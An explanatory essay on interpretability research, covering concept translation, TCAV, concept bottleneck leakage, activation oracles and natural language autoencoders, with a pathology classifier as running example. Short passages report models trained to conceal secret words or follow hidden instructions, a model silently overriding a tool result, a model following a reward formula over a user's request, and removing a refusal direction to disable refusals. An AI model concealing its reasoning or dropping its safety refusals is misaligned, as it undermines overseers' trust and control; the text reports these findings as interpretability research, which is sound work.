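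They begin with Alice, an imaginary user whose spam filter has flagged an email. They consider seven questions she might ask and argue that current explanation methods address only one, how the filter distinguishes spam from other email. The question of what makes an email spam is about the world. They take "Why did the filter flag this email?" and "How does it work?" to be partly about training, which current methods ignore. They think the answers to whether the filter works like her old one and why it disagrees with her are trivial, because complex models hardly ever work like each other or like a person. The remaining question, in general terms, is how to represent a model as a simple function of interpreted attributes.

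An interpreted attribute is one that people can understand and talk about, such as the domain of the sender's address. A technical attribute, such as one coordinate of an email's embedding, is used only in the machine's computations. Which attributes count as interpreted depends on the user. The numerical internet address of the sender's computer means something to a system administrator but perhaps nothing to Alice.

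Translation can be trivial, difficult or impossible. Suppose the filter uses a single digit, which is 1 exactly when the email contains the word "money". Anyone who knows this already has the translation. If the filter instead uses a coordinate that rises and falls with the presence of "money", someone has to discover the connection. If the coordinate matches no term that people have for describing emails, it cannot be translated into existing vocabulary. Renftle and colleagues note that translation has received less attention than approximation.

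For images, they recommend translating before approximating. A short formula of pixel values will not match a good image classifier, because getting from pixels to shapes and objects takes a lot of arithmetic. But people already think in shapes and objects, so an explanation can leave out that arithmetic and describe only what the classifier does with the results. The doctor can learn how fused glands affect the classifier's output without knowing how it finds a gland.

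The division is useful because the two tasks can go wrong separately. Suppose an engineer finds patterns in the twelfth layer that she calls "fused glands" and "bluish tint", and writes a short rule that predicts the label from their strengths. Given the network's values for the two patterns, the rule agrees with the classifier on 95 of 100 slides. The doctor then applies the same rule using her own judgement of the glands and the tint, and it agrees on only 80. The rule accounts for 5 of the 20 disagreements. The other 15 arise because what the doctor recognizes as "fused glands" and "bluish tint" doesn't quite match the patterns the engineer gave those names. A longer rule would not recover those 15, so the engineer would have to find better names or patterns.

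But the claim that explanation methods address only one question seems too strong. Alice's question about her email doesn't have to be about training. An engineer could use patching to find which internal states caused the filter to flag it, without simplifying the filter or knowing how it was trained. Why the filter disagrees with Alice is also not a trivial question if she wants to know where her reasons and the filter's differ. Kim's doctors wanted to compare a model's reasons with their own in the same way. The account by Renftle and colleagues is better seen as describing the form in which most users need their answers than as a limit on what research can find out.

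Translation also assumes that a network contains something to translate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this assumption by arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Some philosophers doubt it, and one way to argue for their doubt is to examine how people's own concepts arise.

### Two pictures of the world

Phenomenology is a philosophical tradition, founded by Edmund Husserl, that studies how things appear in experience. Its practitioners suspend judgement about whether, and in what form, those things exist outside experience. When the doctor moves a slide under the microscope and adjusts the focus, the image changes, but she still sees the same gland. Husserl would say that she constitutes the gland as one object, meaning that she takes many appearances to be appearances of one thing, not that she invents it.

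*Constituting What Counts*, a 2026 workshop paper, applies this idea to AI. It argues that people and AI systems each constitute a picture of the world from their own position, and that these pictures do not automatically match. It proposes building a meeting point where the two pictures can interact, rather than trying to teach the machine the right ontology (the correct stock of things and categories). The aim is to keep whatever the model reasons about answerable to what people care about.

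People and machines have different roles at the proposed meeting point. The paper borrows a distinction from DOLCE, a formal scheme for classifying what exists. Endurants, such as a gland or a patient, are wholly present whenever they exist. Perdurants, such as an infection or the growth of a tumour, unfold over time. People fix the endurants, and machines infer the perdurants that involve them. The doctor would specify which glands and which patient are under discussion, and the system might then infer that cells are spreading from one gland into the surrounding tissue. The paper assigns the task of picking out objects to people because they are accountable for the result and are situated in the circumstances where it matters. It does not claim that machines are incapable of the task.

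Accountability is a good reason to let the doctor decide what a diagnosis is about, but it doesn't obviously support a division between objects and processes. She is as accountable for saying that a tumour is spreading as for saying that there is one. Pathologists also look for inflammation, which is a process.

The proposal also seems better suited to designing new systems than to explaining existing ones. A classifier trained on pixels has already learned to respond to whatever reduced its errors. The interface could describe the tint as a process, the uneven staining of the slide, but only if the classifier's reasoning passed through the interface. Otherwise the doctor and the system could discuss glands even though the tint determined the label.

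### Habits instead of representations

Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, use phenomenology to question whether networks have inner representations. They object to the view that a network works by manipulating symbols that each stand for something in an external world. In an ordinary computer, a programmer decides what a 1 in a given memory cell means, but nobody decides what a network's activations mean. Engineers may find an embedding useful as a representation of an image, but Beckmann and colleagues argue that it is then a representation for the engineers, not for the network.

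Their alternative comes from descriptions of skill. Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French phenomenologist, gave the example of a blind man using a cane. At first, the man might work out the cane's position from the pressure on his hand, and from that the object's shape. Once he is used to the cane, he feels the object at its tip without making these inferences. His past experience has settled into a habit, which Merleau-Ponty compared to sediment. Beckmann and colleagues see a parallel with training, which changes a network's weights without storing each example separately.

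Beckmann and colleagues call their method computational phenomenology. Its three steps are to start from lived experience, pick out a particular cognitive process, and compare it with how a trained network carries out a similar task. In one experiment they describe, a person looks at a room through a mirror that tilts it by 45 degrees, and after a few minutes the room suddenly looks upright. Merleau-Ponty thought that objects, and especially faces, prompt the change. Beckmann and colleagues compare this with RotNet, a network trained to classify pictures as rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Maps of its activations show that it, too, responds strongly to faces.

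The comparison is suggestive, but a person and a network could both use faces as a cue and process them quite differently. Beckmann and colleagues themselves note that a person takes in the important parts of a face in a certain order over time, while the network does not.

Beckmann and colleagues' case against representations is strongest against symbols of the kind a programmer assigns, and weaker against representations in the looser sense of patterns that carry information and that later layers use. The last-digit representation that Lindsey and colleagues swapped in Haiku has a specific role, even though nobody assigned it a meaning. Beckmann and colleagues also wrote in 2023 that decomposing a network into symbol-based operations seemed a long way off, and researchers have since traced at least some computations step by step. But the clearest features in Munigety's experiment left most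 of the variation in the activations unexplained, so it would be rash to assume that everything in a network breaks down into parts we can name.

If Beckmann and colleagues are right about some abilities, translating them piece by piece will fail, but one could still compare the whole process with a human one. A pathologist might describe how she first takes in the overall pattern of the tissue and then checks the borders of the glands. An engineer could then test whether the classifier's output depends on both features. This would give the doctor a sense of what the classifier responds to without requiring a word for every activation.

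### Does the machine need a point of view?

Translation doesn't require that things appear to a machine as they do to a person, though talk of a machine's "picture of the world" can suggest this. We can translate a thermometer's reading as "it is freezing" without supposing that the thermometer feels cold. The function *g* requires only a relation between activations and concepts. Andreas and colleagues include beliefs in their criterion, but these belong to an ideal listener who reasons by Bayes' rule. They say that neither people nor their networks generally calculate such beliefs.

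Phenomenological language can be harmless in the same way. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) applies Martin Heidegger's vocabulary to machine learning but presents the result as an interpretive mapping, not a claim that networks have experience. It also follows Heidegger in calling machines "world-less". *Constituting What Counts* needs only a similarly modest reading, on which a network has its own picture if training leads it to group things differently from people. The pathology models that tended to group slides by medical centre would meet that condition. A stronger reading, on which the network experiences objects, would need separate evidence.

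Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* seems to raise a deeper problem. Nagel holds that a creature has conscious experience only if there is something it is like to be that creature. Many bats find their way by making cries and listening for the echoes, a sense unlike any of ours. A person can imagine hanging upside down and catching insects in her mouth, but this tells her what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel concludes that some facts about experience can be grasped only from a point of view similar enough to the creature's own. Objective description misses these facts because it doesn't depend on any particular point of view.

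Even if a network has experience, our inability to take up its point of view, and so to know how things appear to it, doesn't imply that we cannot translate its representations. Nagel's argument limits what a translation can convey about experience but doesn't prevent it from conveying information. Suppose a biologist found a nerve cell in a bat's brain that responded only to echoes that return after 10 milliseconds. Sound travels through air at about 343 metres per second, so such an echo comes from an object about 1.7 metres away. The biologist could say that the cell's response indicates something 1.7 metres away. Her sentence would give a listener the same beliefs about the bat's surroundings as the cell's response does, though it would not convey what hearing the echo is like.

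The argument does suggest a difficulty with human-usable concepts, because a person has to recognise them in new cases as well as reason with them. Someone blind from birth can learn which things are red and which wavelengths look red, but she cannot pick out a red apple by sight. Similarly, a network might respond to a pattern too faint for people to see. An engineer could explain the pattern to the doctor, who could then reason about it but would need an instrument to detect it. This difficulty comes from the limits of human senses, so it would arise even if the network had no experience at all.

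### What phenomenology adds to concepts

Kim and colleagues represent the human side of the translation as a space whose axes are concepts. Phenomenology can improve on this scheme. A doctor sees some of what is on a slide as reasons for a diagnosis, and a list of concept scores leaves this out.

Suppose that glands look fused on two slides. On the first, they have grown together. On the second, they only look fused because the laboratory cut the tissue at an angle, and the doctor can tell. A translation that gives "fused glands 0.8" for both slides may describe the network correctly, but she will take it as a reason to diagnose cancer only on the first. If the classifier treats the slides alike, the name "fused glands" hides the difference that matters most to her.

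An engineer can deal with this case by adding "cut at an angle" to the list of concepts. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who drew on Heidegger to criticise early AI, would have replied that no such list is ever complete, because the relevance of each item depends on further circumstances. This is a serious objection to the hope of writing down everything a pathologist knows. It matters less for explaining one label, because the pathologist can add whatever that case requires.

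Phenomenology also gives researchers a reason to study the people who receive explanations. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) proposes treating encounters with AI as lived experiences as well as sources of measurable outputs. A hospital could ask doctors to describe what they noticed on a slide before and after reading an explanation. Their descriptions could reveal that the explanation drew their attention to the glands and away from something else, which an accuracy score would not show.

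Researchers still need examples, measurements and interventions to read a network's activations, and they can state most of what they find in terms of concepts without mentioning Husserl. But phenomenology can help them choose the examples. To define "fused glands" for the classifier, the doctor should include slides on which the glands only look fused and mark them as negative examples.

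## Can human concepts be located inside a network?

Once the doctor has chosen slides that show fused glands, an engineer can run them through the classifier and look for what their activations have in common. The best-known method for this is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, which Been Kim called a translator for humans. Kim and colleagues designed it to work without changing the network, and a user can test for any concept she can illustrate with examples, even one that played no part in training.

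### From examples to a score

Suppose the doctor wants to know how fused glands affect the label "cancerous". The engineer picks a layer, say the twelfth, and they proceed as follows.

1. The doctor collects slides that show fused glands. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Kim suggested about 20. The engineer adds a set of random slides for comparison.
2. The engineer runs both sets through the classifier and saves the activations in the twelfth layer.
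3. He trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. If each slide is a point, this means placing a flat boundary between two clouds of points.
4. He takes the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the fused glands, and scales it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector, *v*.
5. For each cancer slide in a separate collection, he calculates how the output would respond if the activations moved a tiny distance along *v*.
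6. He reports the share of those slides on which the output would rise.

The quantity in step 5 is the sensitivity,

*S*(*x*) = lim(ε→0) [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*,

where *f*(*x*) is the list of activations for slide *x*, and *h* is the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for cancer. The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast that score changes as each activation rises. The result of step 6 is then

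TCAV score = (number of cancer slides with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of cancer slides).

In the layer with two activations, the direction for fused glands is (0.6, 0.8). If the output rises at a rate of 0.5 with the first activation and falls at a rate of 0.2 with the second, the sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.14. This is positive, so the slide counts. The 2.6 calculated earlier with the same direction measures how strongly a slide shows fused glands. A slide can show them very strongly and still have a sensitivity of zero if the later layers don't use that direction.

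Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the sensitivity is positive on 164 of 200 cancer slides. The TCAV score is 164/200 = 0.82.

A linear classifier will find some direction between any two sets of images, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random images each time. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless direction. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes the test as comparing the concept's scores with those of random directions. In one network, the test rejected a "dotted" direction that had scored high for zebras.

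### What a score of 0.82 means

The score counts how many sensitivities are positive, regardless of their size. Suppose the sensitivity is +0.01 on each of the 164 slides and −0.5 on each of the other 36. The average is (1.64 − 18)/200, or about −0.08, so a small move towards fused glands lowers the output on average, even though the score is 0.82. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that accounts for size.

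Passing the significance test doesn't show that a concept matters much either. If the scores from 500 runs average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045. The average is then more than four standard errors above 0.5 and passes easily, even though the direction raises the output on barely more than half of the slides.

In the interview, Kim gave a simpler account of the score, as the amount by which the probability of cancer increases when one adds the pictures of fused glands. On that account, 0.82 would be an enormous effect and 0 would be none. The paper defines the score as the share of slides on which the output rises, so 0.82 doesn't measure how much it rises, the neutral value is about 0.5, and 0 means that it rises on no slide. A doctor who knew only the interview account might take a score of 0.3 for "blue" as a sign that the tint moderately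 favours cancer, when moving towards blue fails to raise the output on 70% of the slides.

### Tests with known answers

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how often the captions were wrong. Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without captions. If a network stayed accurate, it had been using the picture.

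The TCAV scores agreed closely with these results. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, the score for the picture rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the accuracy without captions. Maps of the important pixels did much worse. Fifty people used them to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, and were right 52% of the time. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

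Kim and colleagues also tried the method on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4. For grade 1 images, the method gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. This fits the network's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less importance at grade 1. The score suggested a likely cause of the errors in terms she already used, but confirming it would require changing the network.

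### Directions that mean something else

Many properties occur together, which makes them harder to tell apart than pictures and captions. Nicolson and colleagues generated images of simple shapes and trained a network to report, among other things, whether an image contained a striped triangle. In one version of the data, only triangles could be red, though triangles came in other colours too. The network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably didn't rely on colour. But "red" got a high score, along with "striped" and "triangle", because the direction for red pointed partly towards triangles.

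The same could happen to the doctor. If most of her examples of fused glands come from the hospital with bluer slides, the direction will partly reflect the tint, and the tint may account for the high score. The significance test would not reveal this, because all 500 runs use the same examples from her and change only the random slides.

The results also depend on which layer is tested. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers could pick out colours in every layer but did better on objects in later ones. In the experiment with shapes, "cross" seemed to favour the label "solid red square" in one layer and to count against it in another. Nicolson and colleagues found that the effect in at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite direction from the rest in 23% of the cases they examined with shapes, and in 14% with an ordinary photograph classifier. They recommend testing several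 layers.

The hardest problem may be choosing examples that capture what a doctor means. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma and looked for 12 clinical concepts that experts had labelled, such as irregular streaks. With random comparison images, the linear classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose to 60–75% with comparison images that the experts had marked as lacking the structure. But then the directions for regular and irregular blood vessels were similar when they should have been different. The researchers suspect this is because both concepts had the same comparison images, in which case both directions may represent little more than "blood vessels".

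Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of directions could give meaningful scores for the medical concepts, even though irregular features scored as favouring melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, whichever comparison images the researchers used. The method worked worst on the properties that needed an expert to identify. It worked best on those that were easiest to see, such as rulers and dark corners, which have nothing to do with the patient and which the classifiers found with 80–90% accuracy.

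The doctor's negative examples, in which the glands only look fused, matter for the same reason. If the negative examples were random slides, which rarely contain such glands, a direction for "looks fused" would separate them from the positive examples just as well as a direction for "fused". Some concepts have no suitable examples. Kim pointed out that "love" is hard to express in a picture, and a patient's history of chemotherapy, which a doctor also considers, may leave no visible trace on the slide.

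### Present but unused

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. Examples include the linear classifier in TCAV and the weighted sums that recovered the Othello board. Because a probe only reads activations, it can't show that later layers use the information it recovers. TCAV also measures how the output changes when the activations move in the direction given by its classifier.

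A probe can even succeed when the network doesn't represent the property separately. For example, a network might ignore the tint and represent only whether a slide is cancerous. If 90% of the cancerous slides in the test collection are bluish, and only 10% of the healthy ones are, a probe for the tint can be right 90% of the time by detecting cancer.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this problem with skin-cancer classifiers. They inserted a microscope lens into test images for a network whose training images contained none. As they added the lens to more of the melanoma images, its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance a linear probe assigned to the lens also rose, to as much as 12% of the total for all the concepts and diagnoses tested. Two methods based on concept activation vectors also assigned it substantial importance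 throughout. The right answer need not be exactly zero, because a network can respond to something absent from its training data. But the network was the same in every test, so its reliance on the lens could not have grown.

Their own method, ICON, analyzes all the concepts and the correct label together and divides the variation in a layer's activations among them. When two concepts overlap, it assigns the shared part to the one more strongly linked to the activations. In the last two layers of the same network, ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation to the lens.

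Rane and colleagues then turned to brain scans, where they did not know the answer beforehand. One network estimated people's age with an average error of 2.9 years. Apart from age itself, a probe ranked employment status and sex highest. After accounting for age and the other leading concepts, the researchers found that the network's estimate had no significant dependence on employment status or sex. They did find a significant dependence on each of the three concepts that ICON ranked highest after age, though ICON put each of them below 1%.

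A second network identified binge drinkers with 60% accuracy, and ICON suggested that the network relied mainly on each person's sex. When the researchers retrained it on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53%, close to guessing.

These results cover only image models and come from researchers proposing a rival to probes. The rule for overlaps also has a drawback. If a classifier uses both fused glands and the tint, and the two often occur together, ICON may attribute most of the effect to one and hide the other. Rane and colleagues accept that their method is only observational, and they advise confirming its findings with targeted tests.

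One such test is steering, in which an engineer adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, or removes the direction, and observes how the output changes. The sensitivity in TCAV amounts to the effect of the smallest possible steer. Munigety describes earlier work in which suppressing a single direction stopped chat models from refusing unsafe requests. So at least one behaviour that people have a name for depends heavily on one direction. But that direction may not represent what people mean by "refusing", since it might represent something broader that refusal depends on, such as danger.

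Rane and colleagues note that steering with concept activation vectors has also had side effects when concepts are correlated. If the direction for fused glands also partly represents the tint, adding it will change the tint as well.

### Making a network decide through concepts

Instead of searching for concepts after training, a network's builders can put them in from the start. Koh and colleagues did this in 2020 with concept bottleneck models. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines such a model as two functions in sequence:

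*ĉ* = *g*(*x*) and *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*).

The function *g* turns a slide into scores for named concepts, such as 0.9 for fused glands, and *f* predicts the label from those scores alone. Training requires slides that someone has marked with both the concepts and the diagnosis. If the doctor disagrees with a concept score, she can correct it and see whether the label changes.

A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named after, so giving *f* only these scores doesn't guarantee that the model uses only the concepts. Researchers call this leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes it to passing on probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. For example, *g* might give fused glands a score of 0.9 on bluish slides and 0.7 on the others. Both scores mean "yes", but *f* can tell from the difference whether the slide is bluish.

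*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information about the label *y* that the scores *ĉ* add to the yes-or-no concepts *c*:

leakage = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*),

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the label, in bits. Suppose every slide in a collection has fused glands, half are cancerous and half are bluish. Knowing that the glands are fused leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the label. If 90% of the bluish slides are cancerous and 10% of the others, knowing whether the score is 0.9 or 0.7 reduces this to 0.47 bits. The leakage is 0.53 bits, all of it about the tint and none about glands.

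Leakage doesn't make a model less accurate, so it is easy to miss. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leakage by predicting the label from only the concepts least correlated with that label. If the model's scores for these concepts predict the label better than the true yes-or-no answers do, the scores must contain extra information about the label.

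Rounding every score to yes or no would close this route, but *g* could still base its "yes" on the tint. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) cites evidence that a model can predict a concept accurately while using features that don't belong to it. A bottleneck therefore makes only the last step of a decision readable.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly if it can use only the concepts on its list. In a test on bird photographs, shortening the list harmed models that limited leakage more than those that did not. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and still responds correctly when a person corrects its concepts, and proposes training models to predict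 well when someone has corrected all their concepts.

This argument is strong on accuracy and control but weaker on explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that, when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. But if *f* receives only yes-or-no answers, the doctor can see everything it used, even if the diagnosis is worse. In a leaky model, she sees "fused glands 0.9" and cannot tell how much of that number is about glands. Some designs put the additional information in a separate, unnamed channel, which seems better for her if the model also reports how much that channel contributed to the label.

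### When do a person's concept and a machine's match?

Emanuele Marconato, Andrea Passerini and Stefano Teso propose a definition in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*. Imagine that the doctor has a set of knobs, one for each of her concepts, and can watch the machine's variables as she turns them. The machine's representation is aligned with her concepts if every variable she is supposed to understand has the form

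*M* = μ(*G*, *N*),

where *M* is the machine's variable, *G* is a single human concept matched to it, and *N* is random noise. Each of her concepts must have at least one such variable, and two conditions must hold:

- As long as *G* stays fixed, turning the other knobs does not change *M*.
- As *G* increases, *M* on average always rises or always falls.

Suppose one knob controls how fused the glands are, from 0 to 1, and another controls the tint. A variable equal to twice the fusion is aligned, because the doctor can still recognise it after a change of scale. A variable equal to the fusion plus half the tint is not aligned, because it depends on a second knob. The direction for red in the experiment by Nicolson and colleagues fails for the same reason, since it also pointed away from blue and green. A variable equal to (fusion − 0.5)² depends only on fusion, but it doesn't consistently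 rise or fall as fusion increases. It is 0.25 when the glands are separate, 0 when they are half fused, and 0.25 when they are completely fused, so the doctor could not sensibly call it "fused glands".

Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned variables cannot leak. They illustrate leakage with a model that learned the shape and size of a small figure from pictures in which the figure was always in the centre. When the figure moved towards the corners, the variables for shape and size changed with its position, which they should not have done, and a classifier could partly predict the position from them.

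Some human concepts depend on each other. People expect metal to change colour when it is heated, for example, so Marconato and colleagues extend the definition to require that the machine's variables for temperature and colour change together in the same way. They also allow a group of variables to match a group of concepts, for instance when the machine records a position as an angle and a distance.

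The definition is clearer than "the model understands fused glands", but it is hard to apply to tissue. A researcher who generates pictures of shapes can change one property at a time, but nobody can fuse the glands on a patient's slide and keep everything else the same. The later layers also might not use a variable, even if it is perfectly aligned. And because the test starts with properties the doctor chooses, she will have no name for a variable that responds to none of them.

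## Can a network's internal states be put into ordinary language?

A verbalizer describes a network's activations in words, starting from the activations rather than from the doctor's concepts. Researchers have developed verbalizers mainly for language models. A copy of the model under study makes a convenient translator there, because it can write and already represents things in much the same way. So suppose the hospital also has a language model that reads patients' notes and suggests tests.

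### Asking questions about activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers computes a list of activations for every token. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about these lists.

1. They run the target model on a text and save the activations of some tokens, say three, from one layer.
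2. They write a prompt for the oracle with the number of the layer, three placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text is positive.
3. They run the oracle and, after its second layer, add one saved list to its own activations at each placeholder.
4. The oracle continues as usual and answers in words.

The saved activations may be much larger or smaller than the oracle's own, so step 3 rescales them:

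*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where *h* is the oracle's list at the placeholder, *v* is the saved list, and the double bars stand for length. If *v* is (3, 4), its length is 5. If *h* has length 10, the oracle receives an addition of (6, 8), which points the same way as *v* but is as long as *h*.

The oracle starts as a copy of the target and learns from about a million examples. In some, it answers questions about instructions the target has received, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones whose activations it receives. The researchers know the right answer to every example from the text.

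In the more interesting tests, the text does not contain the answer. In one, 20 versions of a small Google model had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside a model. In another, the target followed a hidden instruction, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Oracles matched or beat every rival in three of four such tests, including methods that only prompt the model, such as having it finish a sentence that starts with "The secret is".

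Naming a secret word one time in five is impressive, but the wrong answers may sound as confident as the right ones. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and they observe that an oracle often answers even when its confidence is low. If a doctor asks an oracle which disease the activations of the hospital's model represent, it will probably name one even if they represent none.

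### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder does without the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together at Anthropic. The verbalizer *V* receives one activation list *h* and writes a description *z*. The reconstructor *R* receives only the description and tries to rebuild the list. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the copy:

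loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖², where *V* writes *z* after receiving *h*.

The idea is that the reconstructor has nothing but the words to go on, so the words must carry what was in the activation. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.80 and the reconstructor's error is 0.24, the fraction is 0.7.

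The reconstructor can be trained in the ordinary way, by comparing its output with the original activation. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning because it has no correct description to copy. Each description it writes is scored by how closely the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it, and training makes high-scoring descriptions more likely. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer's writing drifts from how it wrote at the start.

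The loss doesn't require the description to be in English, or even to make sense. In some early runs, the verbalizer's output degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The starting point therefore matters a lot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer first learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This preparation alone gave a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4, and reconstruction training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Roughly half of the final score comes from one model's guesses about what another would be thinking, and the researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

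They also checked whether the two models had developed a private code hidden inside ordinary sentences. If they had, rewording a description should have made the reconstruction much worse. Paraphrasing the description, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

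As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more informative in five settings where the researchers could predict what an activation would contain. Some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one test with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The researchers add that a language model would probably do well on all five tests just by reading the input. The tests can therefore show that one autoencoder is better than another, but not that either provides information beyond what is in the input text.

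### From a description to a test

The case studies are better evidence, because the researchers checked each description by some other method. In one, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. To check this, the researchers traced the causes of the answer, much as Lindsey and colleagues had done for 36 + 59. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed the feature for 92 that came from the tool.

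In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply. They searched the training data and found such examples.

The reconstructor also makes it easy to intervene on the model, because an engineer can edit a description and turn the result back into activations. Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference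 between the results to the model's activations. The model then ended the poem with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

This might only mean that putting "mouse" into the activations makes the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids that problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often, though the edit mentioned no number. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

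### Fluent and false

Some statements in the descriptions are false. The description of the line about the carrot, for example, quoted an earlier sentence that did not exist. To study such confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model go through a set of descriptions, extract every checkable claim about the input, and check each one against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer might correctly identify the Joseon dynasty but then name a chronicle that isn't in the passage. Most false claims were still related to the input text.

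True claims were also more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, which helped to tell them apart. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this is a weak test of any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, which suggests that reconstruction training neither causes nor reduces confabulation.

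The researchers recommend reading descriptions for their themes and trusting a detail more if it recurs. This suits someone looking for ideas to test. It is less helpful to a doctor, who may need to know whether the model took a drug to be the treatment or the cause of the symptoms, because both fit the same theme. The signs that a claim is true, such as recurrence, also come only from studying claims about the input text. Nobody has shown that they work for claims about what a model plans or believes, which can't be checked against that text.

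Asking a question can make confabulation harder to notice. Fraser-Taliente's team trained its own oracles, and when the team asked one about a request to bypass electronic locks, it invented an irrelevant story about memorable brand names. Rewording a question also changed the oracles' scores by up to 10 percentage points. An autoencoder gets no hint about what the researcher hopes to find. If its output mentions Russian, that is better evidence that the model inferred that the user spoke Russian than an oracle's "yes" to a direct question about it.

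### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

A description can be true and still reveal nothing about the model. Suppose the notes mention chest pain and the verbalizer outputs "the model suspects a heart attack." The verbalizer may have recovered only "chest pain" from the activations and inferred the heart attack on its own.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with LatentQA, the training method that activation oracles extend, and with an older method that needs no training. They used a common benchmark in which, for example, the target is given a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the target's activations. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, LatentQA averaged 64% accuracy across six kinds of question. The same model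 did equally well when given only the text. With a second model, accuracy was 61% with LatentQA and 68% with only the text.

The researchers then trained a model to recover the input text from the activations and answered the questions from the recovered text. When the model was given the activations of every token in a layer, the answers were about as accurate as LatentQA's on most kinds of question. A verbalizer could therefore pass the benchmark by recovering the target model's input and answering the questions itself.

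Li and colleagues separated the two models' knowledge by teaching the target model facts about invented people, such as their home countries and favourite foods. When the facts fitted the names, as when someone with a Spanish-sounding name came from a Spanish-speaking country, LatentQA named the country correctly 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%. When they invented the countries and foods as well, the verbalizer scored zero on every kind of question, though the target had learned the facts. When they instead taught the facts only to the verbalizer, it gave answers that the target could not have known, and 45% of its answers about favourite foods matched the facts it had learned.

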